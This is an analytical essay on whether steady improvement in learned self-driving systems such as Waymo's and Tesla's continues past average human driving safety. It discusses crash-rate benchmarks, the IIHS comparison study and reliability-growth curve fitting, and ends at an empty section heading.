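# Whether steady improvement in a learned driving system continues past average human performance

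## The argument and the background it needs

A learned driving system gets its behaviour mainly from models trained on data, not from hand-written rules. The models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers by working through examples. The input comes from cameras and, in some cars, also from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The output is either a path for the car to follow or steering and braking commands.

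Two American companies supply much of the public evidence on how learned driving systems improve. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a driverless taxi service. Tesla sells private owners a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD) and also runs a much smaller taxi service.

Driving systems vary in how much of them is learned. Older designs had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. In an "end-to-end" design, one network turns raw pixels into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described version 12 of FSD this way on an investor call, saying that no engineer writes down how far to turn the wheel because the network learns that from data (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call*, 2024). Waymo's system also counts as learned. The company has likewise moved to fewer and larger models,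 though it keeps a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

### One turn of the development pipeline

The development pipeline is the repeated cycle of collecting driving data, finding failures, retraining, testing and releasing. Suppose a van cuts across three lanes of a freeway and a Waymo car brakes later than it should, though nobody is hurt. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what would happen next.

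The car logs the event. A trained model that Waymo calls the Critic reviews the logs and flags the late braking as poor driving. Feedback from riders can also alert engineers to an event. Other software labels the recording. The pipeline then generates a better manoeuvre for the same scene, here earlier braking, and adds it to the training data. Retraining moves the network's output in similar scenes towards the better manoeuvre. Waymo does this first with models too big to run in a car, then trains smaller models to reproduce their output and installs those in its vehicles.

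Waymo then tests the new model. The simplest test replays the recording, but the van in it follows the same course whatever the model does. In a closed-loop test, simulated or real, the system's actions change what happens next, so if the car brakes earlier, the traffic around it reacts. Waymo's simulator can also start from a real event and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images, as Waymo (2026) shows with a vehicle driving the wrong way. One recorded event can therefore become many test cases. If the Critic no longer detects the late braking and a safety review finds no unreasonable risk in the new version, Waymo releases it to the fleet and the cycle starts again.

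Training takes two main forms. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to score well on a stated goal, such as arriving without a collision. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in its simulator, where mistakes can't injure anyone. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, but it reports that it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones.

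Tesla's cycle, as Elluswamy described it in 2024, is broadly similar. In a given week, the company trains hundreds of networks and runs them on millions of stored clips, including critical events such as a person jumping out in front of the car. It runs simulations, then gives promising builds to its own test drivers in several cities. A build that does better than the previous week's goes to about 2,000 employees, then to customers. Tesla watches for critical events across the fleet and adds the failures to the training data.

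That comparison with the previous build is the main reason to expect each release to be at least as good as the last, since software that does worse on the tests should not ship. The comparison can reject bad candidates, but it cannot ensure that a better one turns up next time or that the tests resemble real driving. At Waymo, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. A blind spot in that model could in principle affect all three, and the pipeline would then miss the failures that are most important to find.

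### Supervised and driverless operation

In supervised driving a person sits at the wheel, watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. This is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which the industry uses. In driverless operation nobody sits in the driver's seat, and the system has to handle whatever happens. A Level 4 system can do this within its operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and hours in which it may drive. A Level 5 system could do it on any road at any time.

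FSD in customers' cars is a supervised system. Tesla states on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the features do not make the car autonomous or replace the driver. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year.

Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, are driven with no human in the driver's seat. Waymo had more than 200 million of them by August 2026. Almost all of Tesla's miles were driven with a human in the driver's seat. Carscoops reported that Tesla's cars had passed 10 billion miles with FSD engaged by May 2026. Tesla's driverless taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres, about 2 million miles, by the end of September, according to a Chinese news report on the company's results (苏,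 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

A crash rate from supervised driving measures the car and the person together, while one from driverless operation measures the car alone. If the person takes over in time to prevent a crash, the system's failure doesn't appear in the crash statistics. These takeovers are still useful for training, so a large supervised fleet can speed up improvement even while the system's own crash rate remains unknown. Waymo calls the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit" because, it argues, human supervisors unconsciously smooth over situations that a car alone would have to face. Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to any system whose record comes from supervised miles.

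### The premises, and who holds them

The usual measure of safety is crashes per million miles: the number of crashes of a stated kind divided by the miles driven in millions. The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers against which one compares a system, for stated roads, vehicles and crash types. The crossing point is the moment at which the system's crash rate falls below that benchmark. With these terms the argument is short:

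1. Each round of the development pipeline lowers the system's failure rate.
2. Nothing in the process refers to the human level. Engineers remove a failure because it is a failure, whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.
3. So nothing should stop the improvement at the human level, and the system will pass it.

Tesla's leadership has made this case for a decade. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, the chief executive's published strategy, Musk (2016) promised a self-driving capability "10X safer than manual via massive fleet learning". On the 2024 call Musk said it was "only a matter of time before we exceed the reliability of humans", and explained that whenever something goes wrong, Tesla adds the event to its training data. Elluswamy added that performance had followed regular trends as data, model size and computing power increased, and that Tesla could estimate future progress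 from those trends, which had generally held. By October 2025 Musk was confident of unsupervised driving at a safety level "much greater than a human", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

Waymo shares the first premise. Waymo (2024) said that its models can learn and improve with every mile its cars drive. The company is more guarded about what follows from it. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. He comes close to denying that the training cycle is enough by itself, and his company has by far the longer driverless record of the two.

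Some advocates have attached mileages to the argument. The 2016 plan expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes a January 2026 post in which Musk said safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's fleet passed that figure within months, and its customers still had to supervise. This is evidence against Musk's figure, but much weaker evidence against the three-step argument, which contains no dates or mileages. Their absence protects the argument but also weakens it, because waiting can never refute a claim that something is "a matter of time".

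The second premise is also less secure than it sounds. Elluswamy told investors that the network learns how to take an intersection from how people do it, so human driving does enter the training as the example to copy. How much this matters depends on what the training rewards.

### Three conclusions that often run together

People who accept the argument tend to draw one of three conclusions from it, and often all of them at once:

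- the system will pass the average human driver;
- it will keep improving after that;
- it will become many times safer than the average human driver.

Suppose, for illustration, that the human benchmark is 4 crashes per million miles. If a system reaches 3.6 and stays there, it has passed the average human, but the second and third conclusions are false. If it keeps improving forever but only approaches 3.2, the first two conclusions are true and the third is false. The third conclusion entails the first, because a system many times safer than the average human must have passed the benchmark, but the first does not entail the third.

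Musk's statements imply different targets. Exceeding human reliability would mean any figure below 4 on this scale. Half the human accident rate, which Musk said in 2024 regulators would find difficult to ignore, would mean 2, and the tenfold gain in the 2016 plan would mean 0.4. Evidence that is quite good for showing a figure below 4 may be nearly useless for showing one as low as 0.4.

The comments under *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, show why. One reader argued that a car might never handle certain very rare events and still crash much less than people do, because most human crashes come from a small number of common mistakes. Brooks had told another reader that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". The two remarks are compatible. Suppose a system eliminates every common mistake but still has 1 crash per million miles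 in rare situations. That is a quarter of the human benchmark of 4, but the system can't improve further until it deals with the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the remaining risk.

### "Implies" as proof and "implies" as evidence

The argument fails as a proof, as a small example shows. Suppose a system starts at 12 crashes per million miles, and each round of improvement halves the distance between its current rate and 5. The rate runs 12, 8.5, 6.75, 5.875 and so on. It falls every round but always stays above 5, so it never reaches the benchmark of 4. The 5 here is a floor, a failure rate below which a given process of improvement cannot go, however long it runs. A floor can come from the sensors, the training data or the tests, and it can lie above the benchmark by accident, so a system can fall short of the human level even if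 nothing about that level stops it.

The proof would work with an added premise that each round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining crashes, because the rate would then eventually fall below any positive number. With a starting rate *f*, a target *t* and a share *c* removed per round, the system reaches the target once the number of rounds is at least ln(*f*/*t*) / −ln(1 − *c*). A system that starts at 12 and loses a tenth of its crashes each round gets below 4 in 11 rounds, and below 0.4 in 33. The tenfold claim therefore needs the same proportional gain to last three times as long, even after the easy failures are gone. Whether it does is a factual question about a particular pipeline, which general reasoning about pipelines cannot settle.

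Evidence is a weaker standard than proof, but it is more useful for judging a particular system. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. When a system still crashes at three times the human rate, we would expect to see much the same steady improvement whether it will end up far below the human rate or level off just above it. Steady improvement at that stage therefore mainly rules out a pipeline that has already stalled. It would be stronger evidence that the system will pass the human rate if the proportional gains had not shrunk as the system approached that rate, and stronger still if a similar system had already passed it and kept improving.

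The inference could go wrong for a given system in any of these ways:

- Human drivers have no single crash rate, so a system may be past the benchmark on some roads and for some kinds of crash and short of it on others.
- Several curves can fit the same history of improvement, including some that flatten out above the benchmark.
- A system that learns by copying people may take over their errors along with their skill.
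- The long tail may contain so many separate situations that each fix removes less risk than the one before.
- Serious crashes are so infrequent that even a large fleet may not have driven far enough to show whether it has passed the crossing point.
- Gains may slow or end after the crossing, when the remaining crashes are ones that better driving by the system can do little to prevent.
- A falling crash rate may reflect easier roads or more alert supervisors, with little change in the software.
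- Retraining may bring back an old failure, and since every car in a fleet can run the same software, one fault may be present in all of them at once.

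## Choosing the human benchmark

The human crash rate covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or aggressive, so a sober driver who pays attention should do better than the average.

The rate also depends on where people drive. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares human drivers' fatal crash rates in the 50 most populous urban areas of the United States. On surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, the rate in Memphis is 8.4 times the rate in Boston. A system that exactly matched the national average would have about three times the fatal crash rate of Boston's drivers and about a third of the rate of Memphis's. Across all 50 areas, surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways.

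Crash risk also depends on the time of day. Human drivers cover only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but crash rates in those hours are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and up to about 6 times the average at weekends. A taxi fleet that works late therefore drives in riskier conditions than the average commuter.

Each severity of crash has its own benchmark. In the five areas where it publishes results, Waymo estimates that human drivers have, per million miles, 3.77 crashes with any injury, 1.61 in which an airbag inflates, and 0.21 with a serious injury or death.

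### How researchers build a benchmark

Most benchmarks divide police-reported crashes by an official estimate of miles driven. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo's researchers do this and what the alternatives are. Insurance claims capture more crashes than police reports do, but insurers generally don't measure mileage directly. Studies that put recording equipment in volunteers' cars detect even small bumps, but the largest one discussed in the paper covers about 34 million miles, which is too few to estimate how often serious injuries occur. Police records cover billions of miles and anyone can check them, but they omit unreported crashes.

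The human crash rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's rate does. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the mileage estimate includes both cars' miles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

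The crashes and the miles must also come from the same roads and the same kinds of vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a 2017 comparison of Google's cars with human drivers counted crashes of passenger vehicles on all roads, but miles driven by all vehicles on city-maintained roads only. Waymo's benchmarks use passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where its taxis run.

The next step is to correct for unreported crashes. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Police records would then hold 68% of the true number, and dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. Waymo applies this correction to the benchmark for crashes with any injury, but not to the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks. The adjustment is large to rest on one national estimate,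 and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city.

The last step is reweighting by where the fleet drives. Suppose people drive half their miles in quiet suburbs, with 2 crashes per million miles, and half downtown, with 8. The human average is 5. A fleet that drives 90% of its miles downtown should face a benchmark of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4. In general

benchmark = Σ *w*ₛ*λ*ₛ

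where *λ*ₛ is the human crash rate in area *s* and *w*ₛ is the share of the fleet's miles driven there.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) applied this formula to 21.9 million Waymo miles, using map cells of a little over one square kilometre. The benchmark for police-reported crashes rose 38% in San Francisco, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, and from 4.31 to 4.91 in the county that contains Phoenix. The benchmark for serious injuries in Los Angeles hardly changed.

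All these researchers worked for Waymo, and the adjustment mostly helped their employer. It is still right in principle, and it can also count against Waymo. The company's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so reweighting lowered the benchmark for those miles. The adjustment factor rose above 1 only as the service spread to busier districts.

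Driving times can be matched in a similar way. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimate in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that people who drove at the same places and times as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall average, depending on the type of crash. Weather is harder to match because nobody has counted how many miles people drive in heavy rain or fog.

### The Insurance Institute study

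The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. To account for unreported crashes, the institute removed from the robotaxi record any crash that a person would probably not have reported, and left the police records of human drivers' crashes uncorrected.

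The data came from the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated vehicles. Until 2025 these had to include very minor contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. NHTSA collects the reports mainly to find defects, so they need a lot of work before they can be used to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing the number of such events by miles driven is not enough if the roads and operating conditions differ.

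Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, incidents in which the automation was not engaged, incidents that were not crashes, and two with no usable description. That left 736 crashes.

The three authors then read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the vehicle. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of those happened in driverless operation. Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so the authors could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

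| Area | Waymo driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

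The Austin result rests on two crashes. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. (The paper gives the Austin difference as 3% and the institute's press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%, apparently because of rounding.)

The overall figure may be skewed because human miles are distributed differently across the four areas than Waymo's. Adjusting for this makes little difference. When the four human rates are weighted by Waymo's miles, the benchmark falls from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction becomes 67%.

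The results vary more by type of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less common. Crashes with cyclists were slightly more common than for human drivers, but there were only three such crashes.

The weakest step is judging what a person would report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the same test to the federal reports, and it classed 26.8% of crashes as yes or maybe, against the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, the reduction would shrink from 68% to 61% overall and from 35% to about 19% in San Francisco. The overall finding is robust to a disagreement of this size, but the San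 Francisco figure is much less so.

The institute's count may already favor human drivers. NHTSA's records list police involvement in only 68% of the crashes the institute marked "yes" and 42% of those it marked "maybe", so the institute may have counted more Waymo crashes than police recorded.

### Why Waymo's own San Francisco figure is near 90%

For San Francisco, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below the human benchmark of 6.71. That 90% and the institute's 35% are both calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

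| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any crash a person would report | Any crash with a reported injury |
| Waymo's record | Through December 2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Human drivers | Whole urban area, including Oakland | San Francisco County |
| Unreported human crashes | No correction | 32% correction |
| Reweighted by where the fleet drives | No | Yes |
| Waymo rate | 1.56 | 0.67 |
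| Human rate | 2.40 | 6.71 |

Much of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues also report injury crash rates, which in San Francisco were 0.31 for Waymo and 1.28 for human drivers. Counting only injury crashes therefore raises the reduction from 35% to 76% over the same miles.

Incomplete police records could explain part of that jump. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the 35% might reflect inconsistent reporting. This is plausible because, according to Chen and colleagues, California requires police agencies to send injury crashes to the state database, but some agencies send only part of their other crashes, or none. Missing human crashes make the human rate look too low. But Los Angeles uses the same database and shows no such dip, so this explanation holds only if reporting is worse around San Francisco.

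The rest of the gap comes mostly from the human side, where the benchmark for injury crashes rises from 1.28 to 6.71. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction:

1. In 2022 the human rate for police-reported crashes was 2.55 in the institute's wider urban area, and 5.86 in Chen and colleagues' figures for San Francisco County alone. That is a factor of 2.3. If injury crashes follow the same pattern, 1.28 becomes 2.9.
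2. Correcting for unreported injury crashes means dividing by 0.68, which gives 4.3.
3. Reweighting towards the streets where Waymo drives multiplies this by 1.38, which gives 6.0.

That is close to 6.71. Later data and changes in where the fleet drives could explain the rest. The largest single step is the choice of area. Waymo's choice seems better for the period the institute studied, because the fleet then drove roughly within the county. Teoh and colleagues chose the urban area because official mileage figures exist for it. They call it a reasonable comparison, but driving in a suburb across the bay is a poor guide to driving in downtown San Francisco.

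Waymo defines an injury crash more broadly than the institute did. It counts every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally left out cases where someone complained of pain and then walked away. This helps explain why Waymo's injury rate for its cars, 0.67, is more than double the institute's 0.31. Comparing that 0.67 with the uncorrected human rate of 1.28 is unfair to Waymo, but even then the reduction is 48%.

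Injury comparisons have a bias in Waymo's favour. A driverless taxi often travels empty, so there may be nobody inside to hurt. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes from all companies, against 66% of comparable human crashes. When only occupied cars were counted, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes, 82% across all its cities, is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the result.

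### Stricter benchmarks

The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how replacing average driving would change the number of crashes. Someone who drives a new car, sober and awake, needs a higher benchmark when deciding whether to give up driving.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for all human-driven vehicles and for the newest ones. Liability claims are made by other parties seeking compensation, so they mostly leave out crashes for which the insured driver bears no responsibility. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property-damage claims and two injury claims for the driverless cars. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those of all human-driven vehicles in the same regions. They were 86% and 90%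 lower than those of the newest vehicles, which Waymo defines as model years 2018 to 2021 and which often have driver-assistance features such as automatic braking.

Waymo's rate is 12% of the first benchmark and 14% of the second, so the second is about a seventh lower and harder to beat. For injury claims it is about a fifth lower, though rounding makes both estimates approximate. Newer cars raise the standard by less than one might expect, and by much less than it would take to erase Waymo's lead. The comparison can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the people who buy new cars, who may differ from other drivers in age or habits.

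Waymo has also built a model of a driver who is sober and looking the right way, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes tests that put the software in situations where another road user creates a danger that calls for an urgent manoeuvre. Waymo can then compare the software's response with the modelled driver's.

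Comparison with the NIEON driver is a demanding test of reactions, but it starts when the danger has already arisen. It doesn't measure how often a good driver would have slowed down earlier and avoided the danger altogether. The NIEON driver also has no crash rate, because researchers would need to know how many miles people drive in that attentive, unimpaired state, and real drivers drift in and out of it.

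An invented example shows how much the crash rate for unimpaired driving depends on the missing number, the share of miles driven impaired. Suppose people average 4 crashes per million miles and drive 5% of their miles drunk, drowsy or badly distracted, at ten times the risk of their other miles. If *r* is the crash rate on those other miles, then 0.95*r* + 0.05 × 10*r* = 4, so *r* is about 2.8. If the impaired share is 10%, *r* falls to about 2.1.

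A driving system that never gets drunk or drowsy can still misread a scene that any sober person would understand. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a system's ability to avoid drunk or drowsy errors as "a given", and adds that this alone is not a sufficient measure of its safety.

The law usually judges driving by conduct. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 treats driving as careless when it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea to machines by requiring the government to set safety principles aimed at a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human performance because it excludes drunk and reckless drivers.

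The careful-driver standard also differs from a crash rate because it judges particular actions. A court can ask whether a careful driver would have gone through a particular red light, and the answer does not depend on how many million miles the car had driven without doing so. A system with half the average crash rate could fail that test in some recurring situation, and a system that passed it could still have crashes because other people drove into it. Expressing the standard as a crash rate would require mileage data that is lacking, as it is for the NIEON model.

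### How the choice moves the crossing point

The system in this example again starts at 12 crashes per million miles, and its crash rate falls by a tenth in each round of development. The table shows when it would pass "the human driver in San Francisco", using published rates for police-reported crashes and, in the third row, the invented 5% share of impaired miles.

| Benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Round in which the system passes it |
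|---|---|---|
| County, reweighted to Waymo's driving | 8.08 | 4 |
| County, not reweighted | 5.86 | 7 |
| County, reweighted, impaired miles removed | 5.57 | 8 |
| Whole urban area | 2.40 | 16 |

The system is the same in every row, but the round in which it crosses the benchmark ranges from the fourth to the sixteenth. If the system's crash rate has a floor, the choice of benchmark can also determine whether it crosses at all. A system whose crash rate levels off at 5 would pass the first three benchmarks but never reach the fourth.

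The right benchmark depends on where the system drives. For a fleet that drives mostly in the busiest parts of the county, the first benchmark is the best estimate of how average drivers would do in its place, and the last covers the wrong area. For a system sold to private owners across the whole region, the first would be much too lenient.

The benchmark can also change while a company is improving its software. When Waymo moved from the Sunset into busier districts, the human crash rate for its mix of streets went up. A fleet can pass a rising benchmark without driving any better, as long as its own crash rate rises less than the human one. A claim that a system passed the human level on a certain date therefore requires the fleet's rate and the matching human rate for each period. Using a fixed benchmark across several years of expansion can give the wrong date.

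## Fitting a curve to the improvement so far

Once a company has a benchmark, it can plot its failure rate for each period against it and extend the trend to forecast future rates. The reliability of the forecast depends on what the company counted and which family of curves it fitted.

### What the measures count

Most public curves use disengagements, which are switches from automated driving back to a human driver. California requires companies that test there with a person at the wheel to report disengagements and miles driven. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) presented a fall from 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.20 as a sign of progress.

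Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so a trend shows up sooner. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say it is wrong to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. A nervous test driver may take over when the car would have coped. Some dangerous moments lead to no disengagement, because neither the car nor the driver notices and luck prevents a crash. As the software improves and drivers rarely need to intervene, they tend to watch less closely and trust the car more, so the rate can fall partly because they miss problems. A company can also lower the rate by encouraging its drivers to intervene less.

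Miles per intervention is the inverse of the same measure, and it swings wildly when interventions are few. When a version is new, a single critical disengagement can halve the figure. On the FSD Community Tracker, a website that pools reports from Tesla owners, version 14.1 of FSD reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but later builds of version 14 fell back sharply. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, traced the peak to a handful of drives by people with early access. Roth thinks the true value for version 14 is 1,500 to 2,000 miles.

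Crashes per million miles measure harm directly, and the series can continue after the person has left the driver's seat. But a small fleet has too few crashes to plot a curve with many points. The disengagement series therefore tends to end about where the crash series becomes usable, and joining the two requires converting disengagements into crashes. Roth attempts this by comparing Tesla's report of one major crash per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving with the tracker's figure of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. That ratio cannot be used to estimate how many of the 2,700 would have ended in a crash with no one in the driver's seat, because a person took over in all of them.

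### Three curves

Let *f* be the number of failures per million miles, *t* the time in years, and *n* the total miles driven so far, in millions. Three formulas cover most of the forecasts that people make:

- exponential decline in time: *f* = *f*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*H*), where the rate halves every *H* years;
- power law in miles: *f* = *a* × *n*^(−*b*), where each doubling of total miles cuts the rate by the same proportion;
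- power law with a floor: *f* = *L* + *c* × *n*^(−*b*), where *L* is the floor that the rate approaches.

The curve can plot improvement against the amount of training data or computing power instead of miles, as in the scaling laws researchers have measured for driving models.

If a system has 16 failures per million miles after its first million miles and 4, the same as human drivers, after 16 million, the pure power law through those two points is 16/√*n*, where *n* is millions of miles driven. After 256 million miles it gives 1, a quarter of the human rate. With a floor of 3, the curve through the same points is 3 + 13 × *n*^(−0.925), which gives about 3.1 after 256 million miles. Both curves reach the human rate at 16 million miles, but the second never falls more than a quarter below it.

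The exponential curve gives the failure rate as a function of time. If total mileage doubles every year, the fleet takes four years to go from 1 million to 16 million miles, and the failure rate halves every two years. After four more years, the fleet reaches 256 million miles, and both the exponential curve and the pure power law give a rate of 1. But if the fleet stops growing after the first four years and keeps driving 8 million miles a year, as it did in the fourth year, the forecasts differ. The exponential curve still gives 1 after four more years, while the power law gives 2.3 and takes thirty years to reach 1. A forecast in years therefore usually depends on an assumption, often unstated, about how fast the fleet or its data will grow.

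### How little the data can settle

The next table shows the expected number of failures for the example fleet over each stretch of driving. The last column gives the typical random scatter in that number, which is roughly its square root.

| Total miles (millions) | Pure power law | Power law with a floor of 3 | Random scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 13 | 12 | ±4 |
| 2 to 4 | 19 | 16 | ±4 |
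| 4 to 8 | 27 | 22 | ±5 |
| 8 to 16 | 37 | 35 | ±6 |
| 16 to 32 | 53 | 59 | ±7 |
| 32 to 64 | 75 | 108 | ±9 |

In every row up to the crossing point at 16 million miles, the curves differ by less than the scatter. Adding the first four rows together gives totals of 96 and 85, a difference about as large as the scatter of roughly 10. The difference becomes clear only between 32 and 64 million miles, when the fleet has driven well over twice as far as it needed to reach the benchmark.

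Before the system reaches the human rate, an analyst is in a worse position, because the floor might lie above that rate. A power law with a floor of 4.5 can match a pure power law at the start, where both are at 16, and again at 8 million miles. Between those points it implies 53 failures, against 59 for the pure law, with a scatter of about 8. An analyst at 8 million miles therefore has almost no means of telling whether the system is following the pure law, which reaches the human level at 16 million miles, or the law with the floor, which never does.

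Real records are often noisier than this. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted exponential trends to the disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Cruise's rate per mile fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, while Zoox's stayed flat. The best estimate for Waymo was a fall of 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent random events would. After widening the margin of error to allow for that, the statisticians could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no improvement. Waymo had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, and the change in its true rate over the two years could have been anywhere from a fall of about 70% to a rise of more than a quarter.

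The companies' rates of improvement were a poor predictor of their later results. Waymo later built by far the longest driverless record of the four, while Cruise, which had shown clear improvement, closed its taxi business after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo started with the lowest disengagement rate, so it had less room for easy gains. A forecaster would have done better to compare the disengagement rates themselves than their trends.

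### Reliability growth

Engineers have fitted curves like these since the 1960s to model what they call reliability growth. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported in 1964 that the failure rates of several kinds of machine under development fell along a straight line when plotted against total operating time on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot represents a power law. In Duane's model the total number of failures is *K* × *n*^(1−*b*), so the average rate to date is *K* × *n*^(−*b*) and the current rate is (1 − *b*) times that average.

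The difference between the two rates matters when reading a company's figures, because an improving system's current rate can pass the human benchmark long before its lifetime average does. In the example, where *K* is 32 and *b* is a half, the system's current rate after 16 million miles is 4, the human level, but its average over all the miles so far is 8.

Duane's formula has the failure rate falling towards zero, as do the usual alternatives. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) lists three that software engineers commonly use: the Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull models. In the first, the failure rate at time *t* is *θ*₂/(1 + *θ*₁*θ*₂*t*), which shrinks towards zero, as do the rates in the other two. Anyone who fits only these formulas will therefore conclude that the system eventually passes every benchmark,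 whatever the data look like. Hong and colleagues also fit a flexible curve that makes fewer assumptions about shape. This helps check whether a formula matches the past, but it gives little guidance beyond the last data point.

Forecasters can at least test the formulas on a system's own history. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes such a test on 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models forecast the distance to the next. Most models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers then corrected each model using its own past errors. After the correction, four of the five models they compared gave similar medians, of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The fifth model's forecasts were still too optimistic.

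That is a success for curve fitting, but disengagements are easy to forecast because they happen often enough to correct a bad model quickly. Zhao and colleagues advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. Even when the overall trend is improvement, a new release may be much worse than the last, and the curve will not show this until the new failures arrive. The newest release is the one whose safety matters most, but the curve is fitted without any data from it.

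A finding from ordinary software helps explain why progress might slow without stopping. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of faults in the company's large software products. About a third were so obscure that each would cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time, while a small minority caused most of the trouble customers had. Fixing that minority improves a product quickly, but each later repair prevents few failures. (The section on rare situations explains how such a spread of fault rates produces a slowly flattening curve.) The analogy with driving is loose, because a programmer can often repair one fault at a time, whereas retraining a neural network changes its behaviour in many situations at once, for better or worse.

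### The "nines"

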